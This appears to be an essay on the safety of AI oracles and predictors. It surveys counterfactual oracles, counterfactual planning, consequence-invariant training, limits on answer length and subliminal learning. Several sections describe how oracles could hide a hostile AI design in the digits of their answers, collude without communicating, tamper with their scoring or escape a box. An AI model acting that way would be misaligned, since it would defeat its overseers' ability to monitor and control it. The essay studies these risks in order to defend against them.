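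A commenter under *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that people would ignore all its future answers as well as the current one, so that they could ask again freely. Armstrong objected that the oracle would then be forecasting a world in which n erasures happen in a row, which has probability εⁿ. At an erasure rate of 1%, three in a row is a one-in-a-million event, and the person asking would probably be frustrated and behave oddly. Armstrong would rather make erasures rarer than allow people to ask again.

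### Several predictors with separate draws

People can obey that rule and still have the same problem if someone else has an oracle. In the discussion under Dai's post, a commenter imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual oracle for the stock market and make their own random draws. When one group's program hides its answer, the public still reads the other groups' answers.

Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of company 20, and the public reacts in the same way to whichever forecast it sees. When a program hides the first forecast, the profit is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second forecast, and vice versa. If each oracle learns from its own erasures, both settle on about 10.4 at an erasure rate of 1%, although the profit would be 6 if there were no forecasts. This can happen even if neither oracle has a goal, because each correctly predicts the outcomes it learns from.

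A shared random draw that hides all the answers together would fix this, and both oracles would then forecast 6. One organisation can easily arrange that, but competitors would need an agreement, and each would have to trust the other not to publish when the draw requires silence.

A capable oracle with goals could exploit separate draws deliberately. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong describes two oracles that each hide the design of a hostile AI in the least significant digits of their answers. The AI would reward the other oracle, for example by making its hidden forecast come true. When a program hides the first oracle's answer, people are probably reading the second's, so the first oracle may get its reward. The oracles never communicate, but each includes the design because it expects the other, reasoning in the same way, to do the same. Armstrong adds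 that whether oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions, their incentives and people's precautions.

Under the same post, a commenter argued that the danger might arise without any bargaining. One predictor could forecast share prices and another crop yields, each by simulating the world without itself. Each simulated world would still contain the other predictor, so a pair of answers that both encode a hostile AI could be self-consistent. The commenter proposed that each predictor assume that every system with the same logical structure returns "Null", including any copy inside another predictor's simulation. Nobody in the discussion said how to recognise such systems, and another participant objected that whoever asks the question would have to model the other predictor.

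Building only one oracle, or using one shared draw, helps less against this kind of trade, because an oracle that merely suspects there are others with separate draws has the same reason to include the message.

### A network that learned something else

All of this assumes that the trained network pursues the reward its designers defined. It may not, because training selects a network that scores well, and networks with different aims can do that. Dai lists this among the problems that counterfactual oracles don't solve.

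In the discussion, the researcher Alex Turner objected that a capable system might tamper with the physical machine that computes its score. Dai replied that a program that stores the answer and measures its distance from the outcome leaves little to attack. But he then distinguished a network that minimises the true distance from one that minimises the number the scoring machine produces. The two behave identically as long as neither has an opportunity to tamper, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

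Even the first network is a problem, because it could reduce the distance by changing the outcome. It would have to escape its box first, but it would have a reason to try. Dai concluded that designers need a network that minimises its error while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it isn't. He called this a rather unnatural kind of agent and wondered whether training could reliably produce one.

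The network might also choose answers for their effect on later questions. A commenter called Ofer described a training method that scrambles a network after each failure and leaves it alone after each success. Over a long enough run, this would produce a network whose answers make future questions easy to get right. Ofer later withdrew the argument as applied to gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the network to reduce its error on the current question. Christiano agreed that most common methods optimise each episode separately. Another participant still thought that a network with longer-term aims might be simpler, and so easier for training to find. They had no experiments that could settle which kind of network training tends to produce.

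Dai suggested that a solution might have to examine the network's inner workings as well as its behavior. Without such a method, erasure is a good way to avoid rewarding manipulation but gives no assurance that the network won't attempt it.

### Erasing only inside the model

Holtman's version shows people every real answer. His system learns a model of how the world responds to what appears on its screen. It then builds a second model, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It looks for the text that best predicts the outcome in the planning world, then shows that text to people in the real world.

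For company 20, the planning world contains no forecast, so the predicted profit is 6 and the screen shows 6. Readers always get an answer, and nobody has to run a trial just because a program hid the answer.

It is hard to learn what happens after a blank screen if no one ever sees one. Suppose the system's records contain only forecasts of 10.5 for company 20, each followed by a profit of 10.5. The system couldn't learn from those records that the company earns 6 when nobody publishes a forecast, but it could learn this from a single real erasure. Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies this evidence. He suggests that a more sophisticated system could use occasions when people got an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current one as a blank screen would.

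The design also needs a system with a separate planning step that designers can redirect to a different model. A neural network that maps questions directly to answers has no such step. The design still fails in the same way as the original if people in the planning world respond to a blank screen by consulting a second oracle. Holtman presents counterfactual planning as one of many measures that each lower the remaining risk.

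### Training without feedback from use

LawZero's consequence-invariant training goes further by excluding all feedback that comes from using the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude it from the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. Training may penalise the network for wrongly predicting the effects of its own answers, but not for causing those effects.

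Consequence-invariant training is formally defined using a swap. Suppose that, given everything in the data, a share is equally likely to rise or fall tomorrow. If "rise" and "fall" are swapped throughout the future, and the network's answers are swapped to match, the training must give the swapped network the same score as the original. A score that favoured networks whose announcements push shares up would fail this test, because the swapped network would push them down and score lower.

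The test applies only where such a swap exists, and none exists when the past already determines the outcome. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to certify from a network's behaviour alone. They suggest building it into the objective by splitting the training into two parts, one that fits explanations to past data and one that uses those explanations to predict the future but cannot alter them. They have not yet analysed whether this split satisfies the formal definition.

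Companies routinely run two versions of a forecaster, compare their live accuracy and keep the better one. The rule forbids this because the comparison selects partly for effects on the world. A version that tends to start bank runs and then predict them correctly could win.

Outcomes observed during use can enter the data for a later training run, as ordinary records of what the system published and what followed. The later network can learn from them how customers react to a forecast, but training doesn't reward it for causing the reaction. Errors that appear in use go uncorrected until that run. A team could still hide a random 1% of answers to measure the network's accuracy, since hidden answers can't influence the outcomes.

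### Whether the answers still have to be short

| Design | Who goes without an answer | What it relies on | Limit on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle (Armstrong and O'Rourke) | People, on a small share of questions | A draw the oracle can't predict, a scorer nobody can corrupt, and a network that pursues its reward | None |
| Counterfactual planning (Holtman) | Nobody | An accurate model of what people do after a blank screen | None |
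| Consequence-invariant training (Bengio and colleagues) | Nobody | Fixed data, and no selection of networks by the effects of their answers | A number with B binary digits, or "noprediction" |

Armstrong and O'Rourke present erasure as an alternative to short answers, and say a counterfactual oracle may output as much as people like. That follows if the oracle pursues exactly the reward they define. A network that has learned some other aim could write a manipulative page as easily as an unrestricted system could. The m × p bound limits a network to the permitted answers whatever aim it has learned.

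Short answers also make it harder for oracles to trade, because a whole-number percentage is too short to contain the design of a hostile AI. A commenter on Armstrong's post made a similar point, that the chance of such a message working depends on how many significant figures the answer has. Many short answers could still add up to a long message.

LawZero keeps the restriction in addition to its training method. That is prudent, because nobody can yet calculate the two quantities in its bound on dangerous networks.

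Combining erasure with a short list of answers usually has little downside. An oracle that predicts which share will rise most could choose from a fixed list and be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. It would then have no incentive to pick a share whose price would rise just because the oracle named it. But this doesn't work for every question with a short list of answers. If people want to know which research project to fund, testing the oracle's answer means funding that project and seeing how it does, so the funders have to know the answer. For questions like that, the list of permitted answers remains the main protection.

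## Asking many questions without rebuilding a long message

Limiting the length of each answer doesn't limit the total information in many answers. Someone restricted to yes-or-no questions can still learn a ten-digit telephone number by asking 34 of them, each of which halves the remaining possibilities.

The m × p bound weakens just as fast. Two answers from a list of m can form m² messages, and three can form m³. Reviewers may have approved each answer on the list, but not the combinations.

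### Splitting ten bits between two oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. People could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe messages, but the two halves could form any of 1,024 messages, some of which might be dangerous. If each possible message has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is at most about 0.00003 for one 5-bit answer, 0.001 for two, 0.03 for three and 1 for four.

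Using two oracles this way is safe only if people can check the first oracle's answer before they question the second. Suppose they want to know which of 1,024 compounds, stored in 32 racks of 32 tubes, kills a certain bacterium. The first oracle names a rack. A chemist mixes a drop from every tube in it and tests the mixture. If the bacteria die, the rack is right, and the oracle gets its reward and shuts down. People ask the second oracle to name a tube only after that. Nothing that happens later can add to the first oracle's reward, so its best answer is the right rack.

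Checking also shortens the review. Once people know the rack, only 32 of the 1,024 messages remain, and they can read them all before going on. At a minute per message, reviewing every possible message for four checked 5-bit answers takes about two hours, while reviewing every 20-bit message would take two years without a break.

Now suppose the cure is a mixture of two ingredients, each from a different cabinet of 32, and neither does anything alone. People can't test the first ingredient by itself, so they have to read both oracles' answers, try the mixture and then reward both oracles. Each oracle could therefore supply half of a message that leads to both oracles' release.

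The oracles would not need to communicate. If release is worth 100 times as much as a correct answer, an oracle gains on average by supplying its half whenever it thinks the other has more than a 1% chance of doing the same.

A single oracle that answers both halves could do this more easily, which is why its reward must be episodic. Suppose it collected a running total, with 1 point for each correct half and 100 for release. It could give a wrong first half, miss that point, and then complete the dangerous message to earn the 100. If its reward for the first answer depends only on the chemist's test, it gains nothing by deliberately getting that answer wrong.

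### A day's answers

The table shows how much information a predictor's answers could carry if people and programs asked it a million questions a day. It counts a page of prose as 3,000 bits and a megabyte as eight million bits.

| Permitted answers | Bits per answer | Ceiling for a million answers | Answers that could carry one page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.13 megabytes | 3,000 |
| Yes, no or withheld | 1.6 | 0.2 megabytes | 1,900 |
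| 16 unevenly spaced levels | 4 | 0.5 megabytes | 750 |
| Whole percentages | 6.7 | 0.8 megabytes | 450 |
| A 16-bit probability | 16 | 2 megabytes | 188 |

Two megabytes is about 5,300 pages, and 0.2 megabytes is about 530. Even the narrowest list leaves room for a book.

A predictor that has to look accurate can't use all of this room. If errors of up to one percentage point go unnoticed, a 16-bit answer has about 9.4 bits of hidden room, which comes to 1.2 megabytes a day. A yes-or-no answer has hidden room only when the true probability is close to the cut-off. If that happens in 2% of questions, the predictor can choose freely in 20,000 cases a day. That amounts to about seven pages of text, which could still hold a dangerous message. Switching from 16-bit to yes-or-no answers therefore cuts the ceiling 16-fold and the hidden room about 470-fold.

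### How a loop turns probabilities into text

Language models write by estimating the probability of each possible next word, picking one at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A predictor that returns only probabilities can supply the estimates, and a few lines of code can pick the words and add them to the text.

Bengio and colleagues argue that their 2026 predictor can still predict the next word of a text, as a language model does. For any opening passage, someone can write the statement "the text continues with the word *ship*", and a similar statement for every other word. A language model computes the probabilities of these statements. Bengio and colleagues make this point to show that their design loses no predictive power, but it also means that anyone who can question the predictor freely can use it to generate prose.

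The program can choose the next word from a dictionary of 65,536 words by repeatedly halving the dictionary instead of asking about every word. It first asks for the probability that the word is in the first half. If the answer is 70%, the program picks that half with a 70% chance, then asks about half of the remaining words. After 16 questions one word is left, and each word is chosen with the probability the predictor gives it. A page of 500 words takes 8,000 questions, so a million questions a day yield 125 pages.

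Restricting the predictor to yes or no barely helps, because the program can always pick the likelier half of the possible continuations. It would still produce the text, though with more repetition. The predictor could also be honest throughout, since each answer is a correct estimate of what some writer would put next. If the question describes a skilled blackmailer, the program writes what a skilled blackmailer would probably write.

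Restricting the output to probabilities therefore restricts little unless designers also restrict the questions and the scaffold. They could refuse questions about the wording of texts that don't exist yet, and stop programs from choosing each question based on the last answer. Both rules would also block some harmless uses, such as completing a damaged manuscript.

### Users who build an agent

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that users could turn their predictor into an agent, deliberately or by accident. A user could write a program that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carries out each answer. If the program added new observations to each question, the combined system could also become aware of its own situation.

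For example, an investor might have a program ask the predictor every hour how likely each of 1,000 shares is to rise, buy the ten with the highest probabilities, and include its current holdings in the next question. Even if the investor thinks of this as a forecasting service, the loop has a goal (profit), a means of acting (the trading account) and a memory (the list of holdings), and the predictor supplies the intelligence. The loop therefore has all three pillars of agency, although the network alone has only intelligence in full.

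In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the predictor rate the risk of each question or answer, and that the scaffold withhold answers that look too risky. They require the checking system to be at least as capable as the one it checks. They say technical measures alone can't remove these risks, and they also call for legislation and international treaties.

Checking questions one at a time would probably miss the investor's program, because nothing is wrong with asking whether a share will rise. It would be more useful to ask what would happen if the program ran for a year with a given amount of money. The predictor's operators can ask that only if users have to register their programs, which adds work for everyone who wants to automate anything.

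### Why serious harm should need many errors

LawZero's bound on dangerous networks assumes that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm is severe damage to many initially healthy users. If this took 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, the guardrail would have to wrongly pass all 10,000 replies as safe. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of networks making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

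They call the numbers illustrative and say their theorem doesn't assume independence. That caveat matters because one misconception can cause thousands of errors. Suppose one network in a thousand has learned that people who stop seeing their friends are becoming more self-reliant. That network might then approve every reply that isolates a user, which would make the share of dangerous networks one in a thousand. Serving 100 users adds little protection, since a network without memory gives the same wrong answer to the same question every time.

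A more careful version of the argument is geometric. Treat a network's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question, where the length of the arrow is the total error. Only some dimensions matter for the harm. Suppose there are d = 1,000,000 questions, of which 10,000 matter. If the arrow points in a random direction, the 10,000 questions get 1% of the squared error on average. Call this average share a, and let v be the share that would make the network dangerous. The chance of reaching v is then at most

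exp(−(d / 2) × D), where D = v ln(v / a) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − a)).

If danger requires a share of 2%, the bound is about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. At 1.1%, it is about one in 40 billion, and at 1% the formula gives no protection.

The argument therefore depends on how far a dangerous network must differ from an ordinary one, which nobody has measured. It also depends on errors pointing in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can collapse if a network's typical errors lean towards harmful ones, which could happen if questions about harm are harder than others or rarer in training. They therefore require training to give such questions substantial weight.

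They also propose a way to refute the argument. Researchers could train many networks from different random starting points, group those with similar training error and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that the assumed share of dangerous networks was too low, but finding none would prove little because the search might have missed them.

### What narrower answers add to the argument

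A network with no aim has a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of spelling out a particular dangerous message of 1,000 bits across its answers, whether the message takes 63 answers of 16 bits or 1,000 answers of one bit. Narrower answers therefore don't make this accident rarer, but they spread the message over more questions, which gives people more chances to interrupt it.

The other is a series of false "safe" verdicts, as with the chatbot. A guardrail's decision to block or allow is already a single bit, so 10,000 errors are needed however long its output can be. Here the number of replies that people let through unreviewed matters more than the length of the answers.

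The safety argument covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several predictors interact. This is a serious gap for the 2025 proposal to have one copy check another, since copies of the same network share misconceptions. The argument also doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, agents that people build around it, or honest mistakes due to missing data.

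### Small risks that add up

The scaffold's test for harm applies to one release at a time, so it has the same weakness as a limit on the length of each answer. Suppose it blocks any release that raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.5 or more. Fourteen releases just under that threshold could together increase the risk from 0.1% to about 50%, if their effects add.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the risks from individually acceptable releases could add up. They treat the safety of the whole series as a separate condition for designers to check, and suggest giving the series a total risk budget. If the total may rise by 0.7, which roughly doubles a small risk, and the designers expect 1,000 releases, an equal split allows each release 0.0007. That would raise a 0.1% risk to 0.10007%. A 16-bit probability moves in steps of about 0.0015 percentage points, which is about twenty times too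 coarse to show the change. An equal split therefore works only if the network's internal estimates are far finer than its published ones.

Alternatively, the scaffold can add up the estimated effect of each released answer and stop when the total reaches 0.7. Harmless answers would then add almost nothing to the total. But if the network consistently underestimates the effect of its answers, the total will stay low while the real risk grows.

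### Traits that pass through numbers

Many answers can also have a combined effect on another model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pick up a trait from numbers written by another model, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models with public weights and tested when the effect appears.

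One copy of a model, the teacher, gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers train another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples without showing it the instruction. They then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

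Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named the wolf in up to 50.4%. When the training examples and the test questions both began by telling the model it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9%.

The filter in this experiment is a list of permitted answers, and every number in the data passed it. A reviewer who read any single list of numbers would find nothing about wolves, because the trait showed only in slight preferences for some digits across thousands of examples.

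Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student had the same starting weights, but not when the two came from different base models. One explanation, which Nief and colleagues attribute to other researchers, is that raising the probability of one word also raises the probability of unrelated words. These accidental links presumably differ between models with different starting weights, so training on the same numbers would change another model differently.

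Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The size of the correction, called its rank, had to be neither too small nor too large, and the effect on wolves was strongest at rank 32 and almost gone at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they didn't find it in Meta's Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had also found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies.

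The effect is also easy to miss because it is fragile. The student that chose the wolf in 97.9% of answers chose it in only 0.9% when the test questions began with Qwen's usual introduction. An inspector who used that introduction would have concluded that the student had a weaker preference for wolves than the original model.

A new predictor trained on an old one's answers could pick up the old one's biases, even if every number is on the permitted list. A tendency to understate certain risks would be much worse than a preference for wolves. The danger may be smaller for forecasts than for invented numbers, because a forecaster that has to be accurate has less freedom in choosing its numbers. But the new predictor could also acquire a bias through ordinary copying, since a network trained to match understated risks will understate them.

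LawZero's rewriting step would label an earlier predictor's answers as claims, which should reduce ordinary copying. Experiments are needed to find out whether it would also stop a trait from passing through the digits in those answers. Meanwhile, designers can train on what happened instead of on what the old predictor forecast. This takes longer because they must wait for outcomes, and some questions are never resolved.

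### A budget for questions

The simplest way to limit the total is to cap the number of bits a project may receive. A cap of 1,000 bits allows 1,000 yes-or-no answers or 62 answers of 16 bits. Choosing the cap is a matter of judgement, as is choosing the length limit on a single answer. Everyone on a project should share one cap, because they can combine their answers.

The drawback is that people will run out of bits. A hospital with 50 doctors who each ask four yes-or-no questions a day would reach a 1,000-bit limit in five days. A guardrail that checks a million actions a day can't work under such a limit and needs other protection, such as people regularly reviewing a sample of the actions it allowed.

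A breach shows up in a log of questions. The clearest sign is a total above the budget. Another is a long run of questions that each depend on the last answer, such as 16 in a row that each halve the list of possible words in a dictionary.

### No memory between questions

Both versions of the Scientist AI design require the network to be stateless, meaning its answer depends only on the current question. Bengio and colleagues explain that an agent needs somewhere to keep its goals and its knowledge of its situation, and a stateless network has nowhere to keep them except in the questions. Because a hidden agent might still work out its situation from a question's text, they recommend that questions either not mention the AI or state that it has no connection to the outside world.

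The drawback is that users have to supply the background every time, and they may be tempted to paste in earlier answers. Pasting them in gives the network a memory it can write to, so the scaffold should pass on only the rounded answers needed for the current question.

People can check for a breach by asking the same question twice, some days apart. A stateless network gives the same number both times, apart from small differences due to the hardware. People can also change the last digits of an earlier answer in the background text. If the new answer shifts noticeably, the network is extracting information from those digits.

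The running account of risk requires a record of what the system has already released, which a stateless network can't keep. The scaffold can keep this record in ordinary code and show it to the network only when asking about harm. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to include past questions in the context for those queries.

### Rounding at random

Fixed rounding still leaves a predictor one bit of choice when its estimate is near a boundary. If a scaffold rounds to the nearest 10% and the predictor's true estimate is 65%, it can report 64.5% to get 60% published, or 65.5% to get 70% published.

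With random rounding, the scaffold publishes an estimate between 60% and 70% as one of those two values, and the chance of publishing 70% rises in proportion to how far the estimate is above 60%. An estimate of 62% becomes 70% one time in five and 60% otherwise, so published forecasts still match the estimates on average. Near the old rounding boundary of 65%, the predictor can now only shift the chance of publishing 70% from 45% to 55%. That carries about 0.007 bits, so the predictor would need roughly 140 such answers to send one bit reliably. The hidden information that answers far from a boundary can carry rises from zero to about 0.01 bits each, but the average over all forecasts falls from 0.1 bits per answer to less than 0.02.

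Random rounding doubles the average squared error that rounding adds. It also works poorly for guardrails, because the same action could pass one day and fail the next. The scaffold must randomly round the estimate for each question only once and store the result, or someone could recover the original estimate by asking many times and averaging the answers.

The rounding happens in ordinary code, so people can test it directly. If they feed it 62% ten thousand times as separate questions, it should publish 70% about 2,000 times. A count of 2,300 would be more than seven standard deviations above that, and would show that something was influencing the draw.

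### Checking each part before the next

Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that short answers work best for questions that people can break into parts and check one at a time. Examples include finding the compound in the rack, or finding the fault in a long computer program if engineers can test each half separately.

Each check requires an experiment and adds a delay, and a 20-bit answer split into 5-bit parts needs four checks. Many questions can't be split at all. A research plan may be good as a whole even though no part proves anything alone, and a doctor can rarely test half of a diagnosis.

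A breach shows up as a part that fails its check. One failure may be an ordinary error, so people need to know how often the predictor is usually right. If it normally names the right rack 95 times in 100, three failures in ten questions would happen by chance only about once in 90 sets of ten. After that many failures, people should not ask for the next part, because half of a dangerous message may be harmless if nobody completes it.

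## What science loses when only numbers come back

Scientists sometimes choose among possibilities that people have already written down, as the chemist did when looking for one compound among 1,024. At other times they need to think of a new possibility, and a probability can't supply one.

| Task | What people must write first | What they lose with short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a compound, a project or a place to look | The list | Little, if they can test the choice |
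| Forecast a measurement | The question | Little |
| Compare theories | The theories | The reasons for preferring one |
| Plan an experiment | The theories and the possible experiments | Little, unless every theory is wrong |
| Find where a theory stops holding | Every condition worth asking about | The general rule |
| Find an error in an argument | The steps of the argument | What is wrong with the faulty step |
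| Propose a new theory | Nothing, since writing it is the task | Nearly everything |

### One mechanism among 1,024

Suppose an antibiotic kills a bacterium, and biologists have listed 1,024 ways it might do so. They number the list from 0 to 1,023 and write each number as ten binary digits. Then they ask whether the mechanism is among the 512 whose first digit is 1, whether it is among the 512 whose second digit is 1, and so on for all ten digits. The ten answers give the mechanism's number in binary.

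If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). For the full number to be right 95% of the time, each answer would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Asking a stateless network the same question again doesn't help, because it repeats its error. A majority vote of five separately trained networks would raise the reliability of each answer to 99.1% and of the full number to 92%, but only if their errors were independent. Networks trained on the same data probably make many of the same errors.

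Laboratory tests are a better remedy. If exactly one answer is wrong, the true number differs from the reported one in a single digit, so the mechanism is one of ten others. Testing those ten as well as the reported one raises the chance of success from 35% to 74%. Allowing for up to two wrong answers means testing 56 candidates, which raises the chance to 93% and still saves 968 tests.

This method cannot find the true mechanism if it is not on the list. The true answer to all ten questions is then "no", which gives the number 0 and leads the biologists to the first mechanism on their list. They can prevent this error by making entry 0 "none of these", but they would then learn only that the list is incomplete.

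### What an experiment is worth

Probabilities can also help people decide which experiment to run. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment has a 0.9 probability of a positive result if theory A is true and 0.2 if theory B is true. These probabilities determine the experiment's expected information gain, the usual measure of its value, which is the average amount by which the result will reduce uncertainty about the theories. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to choose questions for a language model to ask.

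The uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the event is certain. Before the experiment, the chance of a positive result is the average of 0.9 and 0.2, or 0.55, and H(0.55) is 0.993 bits. Some of that uncertainty would remain even if people knew which theory was true. It would be H(0.9) = 0.469 bits under A and H(0.2) = 0.722 under B, an average of 0.595. The rest depends on which theory is true, and it is the expected gain:

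0.993 − 0.595 ≈ 0.40 bits.

Bayes' rule gives the same figure. A positive result raises the probability of A from 50% to 0.45 / 0.55, or 82%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.05 / 0.45, or 11%. The uncertainty about the theories starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.684 bits after a positive result or 0.503 bits after a negative one. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.60 bits, a reduction of 0.40.

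The calculation needs only three probabilities, which a predictor can supply, and a few lines of code. People can then compare experiments by the information they yield per pound. If this one costs £10,000, it yields 0.04 bits per thousand pounds. An experiment with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6 yields only 0.21 bits, but if it costs £2,000, it yields 0.10 bits per thousand pounds and is the better one to run first.

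An experiment can have an unpredictable result and still be useless. If both theories give a positive result a probability of 0.5, the outcome won't favor either one. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with Twenty Questions, in which a player tries to identify a hidden person by asking yes-or-no questions. Asking whether the person is European is worth 0.80 bits, but asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal is worth only about 0.01 bits, because the answer would be uncertain even if the player knew who the person was.

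The formula also undervalues experiments that could show every listed theory is wrong. If a result has a probability of 0.05 under both A and B, the expected gain is zero, although a positive result would be a good reason to doubt both. People can correct for this by adding a third option, "something else". If they give it a 10% chance of being true, and the result a 50% chance of occurring if it is true, the expected gain is about 0.1 bits.

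Someone still has to write the theories and propose the experiments, and language models do this unevenly. Choudhury and colleagues found that even strong models concentrate on a few hypotheses and often suggest ones that earlier answers have ruled out. Their method discards those ruled-out hypotheses and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. On average, it raised the success rate at Twenty Questions by 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026) rewarded a model for information gain during training. Its play improved, and some of the improvement carried over to a test based on medical conversations.

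*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which one model asks questions freely and another answers yes or no. The paper trains only the model that asks. A laboratory that copied this arrangement would restrict the answers but still have an unrestricted AI writing the questions. People would need to review that AI's hypotheses and proposed experiments as carefully as any other AI's writing.

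### Questions from the 2019 contest

Armstrong's *Contest* offered $350 for the best question for each of the two oracle designs and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Many contestants forgot to supply a list of answers. One wanted a low-bandwidth oracle to state the most important question in under 100 words.

Armstrong proposed funding a random team beside the one the oracle recommends. This gives judges something to compare, but it barely distinguishes the best team from good ones. If the judges make no mistakes, the best of a million teams always beats a random rival, and the thousandth best does so 99.9% of the time. A predictor could therefore recommend any of the top thousand to serve some other goal, with almost no drop in its team's chance of winning.

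Armstrong also sketched a version for the counterfactual oracle. Whenever a program hides the oracle's answer, people fund two teams chosen at random and compare them. With a million teams, the one the oracle named would be among those two only twice in a million such cases on average, so the oracle would almost never earn a reward.

Another entry, "Bug Finder", asks for the most serious bug in a computer program. Each permitted answer pairs a place in the code with a type of bug, and experts search the chosen place. A short answer suits this task because an expert who looks in the right place can usually see what is wrong. But with a million lines of code and 20 types of bug, there are 20 million possible answers, or about 24 bits. The contestant noted that existing fault-finding software could narrow the list first. Cutting it to 1,000 lines would leave about 14 bits. The experts could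 confirm that the bug exists, but not that it is the worst one, so a predictor could name a minor bug and leave a serious one unmentioned.

One contestant wanted an oracle to rank a million experiments by how much people would learn from each. A program would pick three at random, and people would run them without knowing the oracle's ranking, so it couldn't influence their judgement. Independent experts would then rank the three by what people had learned, and the oracle would score only if its ranking of them matched. Afterwards, people would see the oracle's ten favourites in random order. But the three experiments would include one of those ten only about three times in 100,000, so the oracle would have almost no incentive to choose the ten honestly. The list of ten also carries about 177 bits of information.

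A proposal for inventing materials shows the danger of a badly chosen reward. The oracle would name up to seven substances from a list, each with a percentage, and its score would rise with the auction price of the rights to the new material. Someone replied that the oracle could score highest by inventing something obviously dangerous, so that governments would bid to keep it from each other. With a thousand substances on the list, a recipe would also carry more than 80 bits, which allows far too many possible recipes for people to vet them all.

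Several entries depended on people's opinion of the result. In one, an oracle would choose a paragraph from proposals for making AI safe, and researchers would study it for perhaps three months and then rate their progress. Its author admitted that this rewards apparent rather than actual insight. Armstrong agreed and said the problem would remain until people could measure actual insight.

The contest entries that came closest to recovering whole theories were for counterfactual oracles, which can write at length. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best of these had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. For example, Dai suggested having the oracle predict the best future posts on a research forum. A post can contain a new theory and the reasons for it.

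Cousin_it won $150 for finding a flaw in this approach. Suppose people ask an oracle for the message they would write a week from now, when they would already have read a message from a week after that. A hostile AI that arises years ahead could then pass a message back to the present, one week at a time. The commenters agreed that, to break the chain, people would have to stop using oracles for a week whenever a one-week oracle's answer was hidden.

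### What a number leaves out

Suppose the antibiotic works in a way that nobody has imagined. The predictor might give "none of these" a probability of 97%, which would keep the biologists from wasting a year on the listed mechanisms. But they would still have to think of the real mechanism themselves. They could have a program build a description word by word from the predictor's probabilities, but that would bring back the long messages that the restriction is meant to prevent.

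People also lose the reasons for an answer. A predictor might give an 85% chance that a drug is safe in pregnancy because of records from 3,000 pregnant patients, or because the drug resembles another one that is safe. A doctor would want more evidence before prescribing the drug in the second case, but the number is the same in both. She could better tell the cases apart if she thought to ask how much a new study would change the estimate.

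A theory has a scope, the range of conditions in which it holds. "The drug works only in acidic tissue" covers thousands of cases in one sentence. To map the same limits with probabilities, researchers might have to ask about all 1,200 combinations of five age groups, four levels of kidney function, ten other medicines and six doses. Even then, they would miss the rule if they never thought to ask about acidity.

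Errors are also harder to spot. If someone mislabelled the test tubes in an important study, a chemist reading an argument based on that study might notice that the results were impossible, but she couldn't tell this from a probability of 85%. She can still check whether several answers are consistent, because the probability that A and B are both true must equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. If the predictor gives 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B given A, and 0.6 for both, at least one number is wrong, since 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4. The check doesn't show which one, and a predictor whose answers consistently reflect the bad study will pass it.

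A predictor's answer also depends on whether the question is about the world or about what people will report. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues used a puzzle called Eliciting Latent Knowledge to argue that a well-calibrated predictor can still mislead people if it predicts only what appears in its data. For example, if a company publishes only its favourable trials, a predictor could correctly give a 90% chance that the next published trial will report a benefit, even though the drug has only a 40% chance of working. Scientists need the second number, which is about a cause that nobody observes directly.

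LawZero's Explainer could recover some of the reasons, but it has to write text to do so.

### Protein structures with a confidence score

Biology already has a widely used system that returns predictions without reasons. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns the position of each atom, along with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The output contains only a few kinds of information, but it can be long, since a protein of 300 amino acids has more than 2,000 atoms, not counting hydrogen.

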